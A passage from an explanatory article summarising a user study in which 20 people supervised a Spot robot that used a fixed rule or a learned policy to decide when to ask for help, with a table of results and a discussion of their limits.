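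Jiang and colleagues then asked 20 people, most of them novices, to supervise a four-legged Spot robot outdoors. Each person completed three ten-minute sessions, one without requests, one with the fixed rule and one with the learned policy. In every session, they also had to check whether the robot had identified objects correctly, so every request interrupted other work.

| Average per session | No requests | Fixed rule | Learned requests |
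|---|---|---|---|
| Area explored (m²) | 569 | 596 | 678 |
| Number of requests | – | 17.0 | 10.7 |
| Requests followed by help and progress | – | 47% | 63% |
| Time to recover after a request (s) | – | 14.0 | 11.0 |
| Reported workload (lower is easier) | 51.5 | 43.8 | 39.5 |

With learned requests, the robot explored 14 percent more than with the fixed rule and interrupted people less often. The difference in recovery time was not statistically significant, and people trusted the robot about equally in all three sessions. Multiplying the averages gives roughly 9 unproductive requests per session with the fixed rule and 4 with the learned policy. This probably exaggerates the improvement, because a request counted as productive if the robot made progress before the next one, and fewer requests leave more time for progress. The measures of explored area and workload don't have this problem.

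The learned policy may have done better because it estimates the value of help, or because it recognises trouble better than a fixed rule does. Neither the simulation nor the user study can distinguish these explanations, because neither included the same network trained only to predict when the robot would get stuck. Zhang and colleagues distinguished them for software agents by changing only the training label, and a similar test in Jiang and colleagues' simulator could do so for robots.
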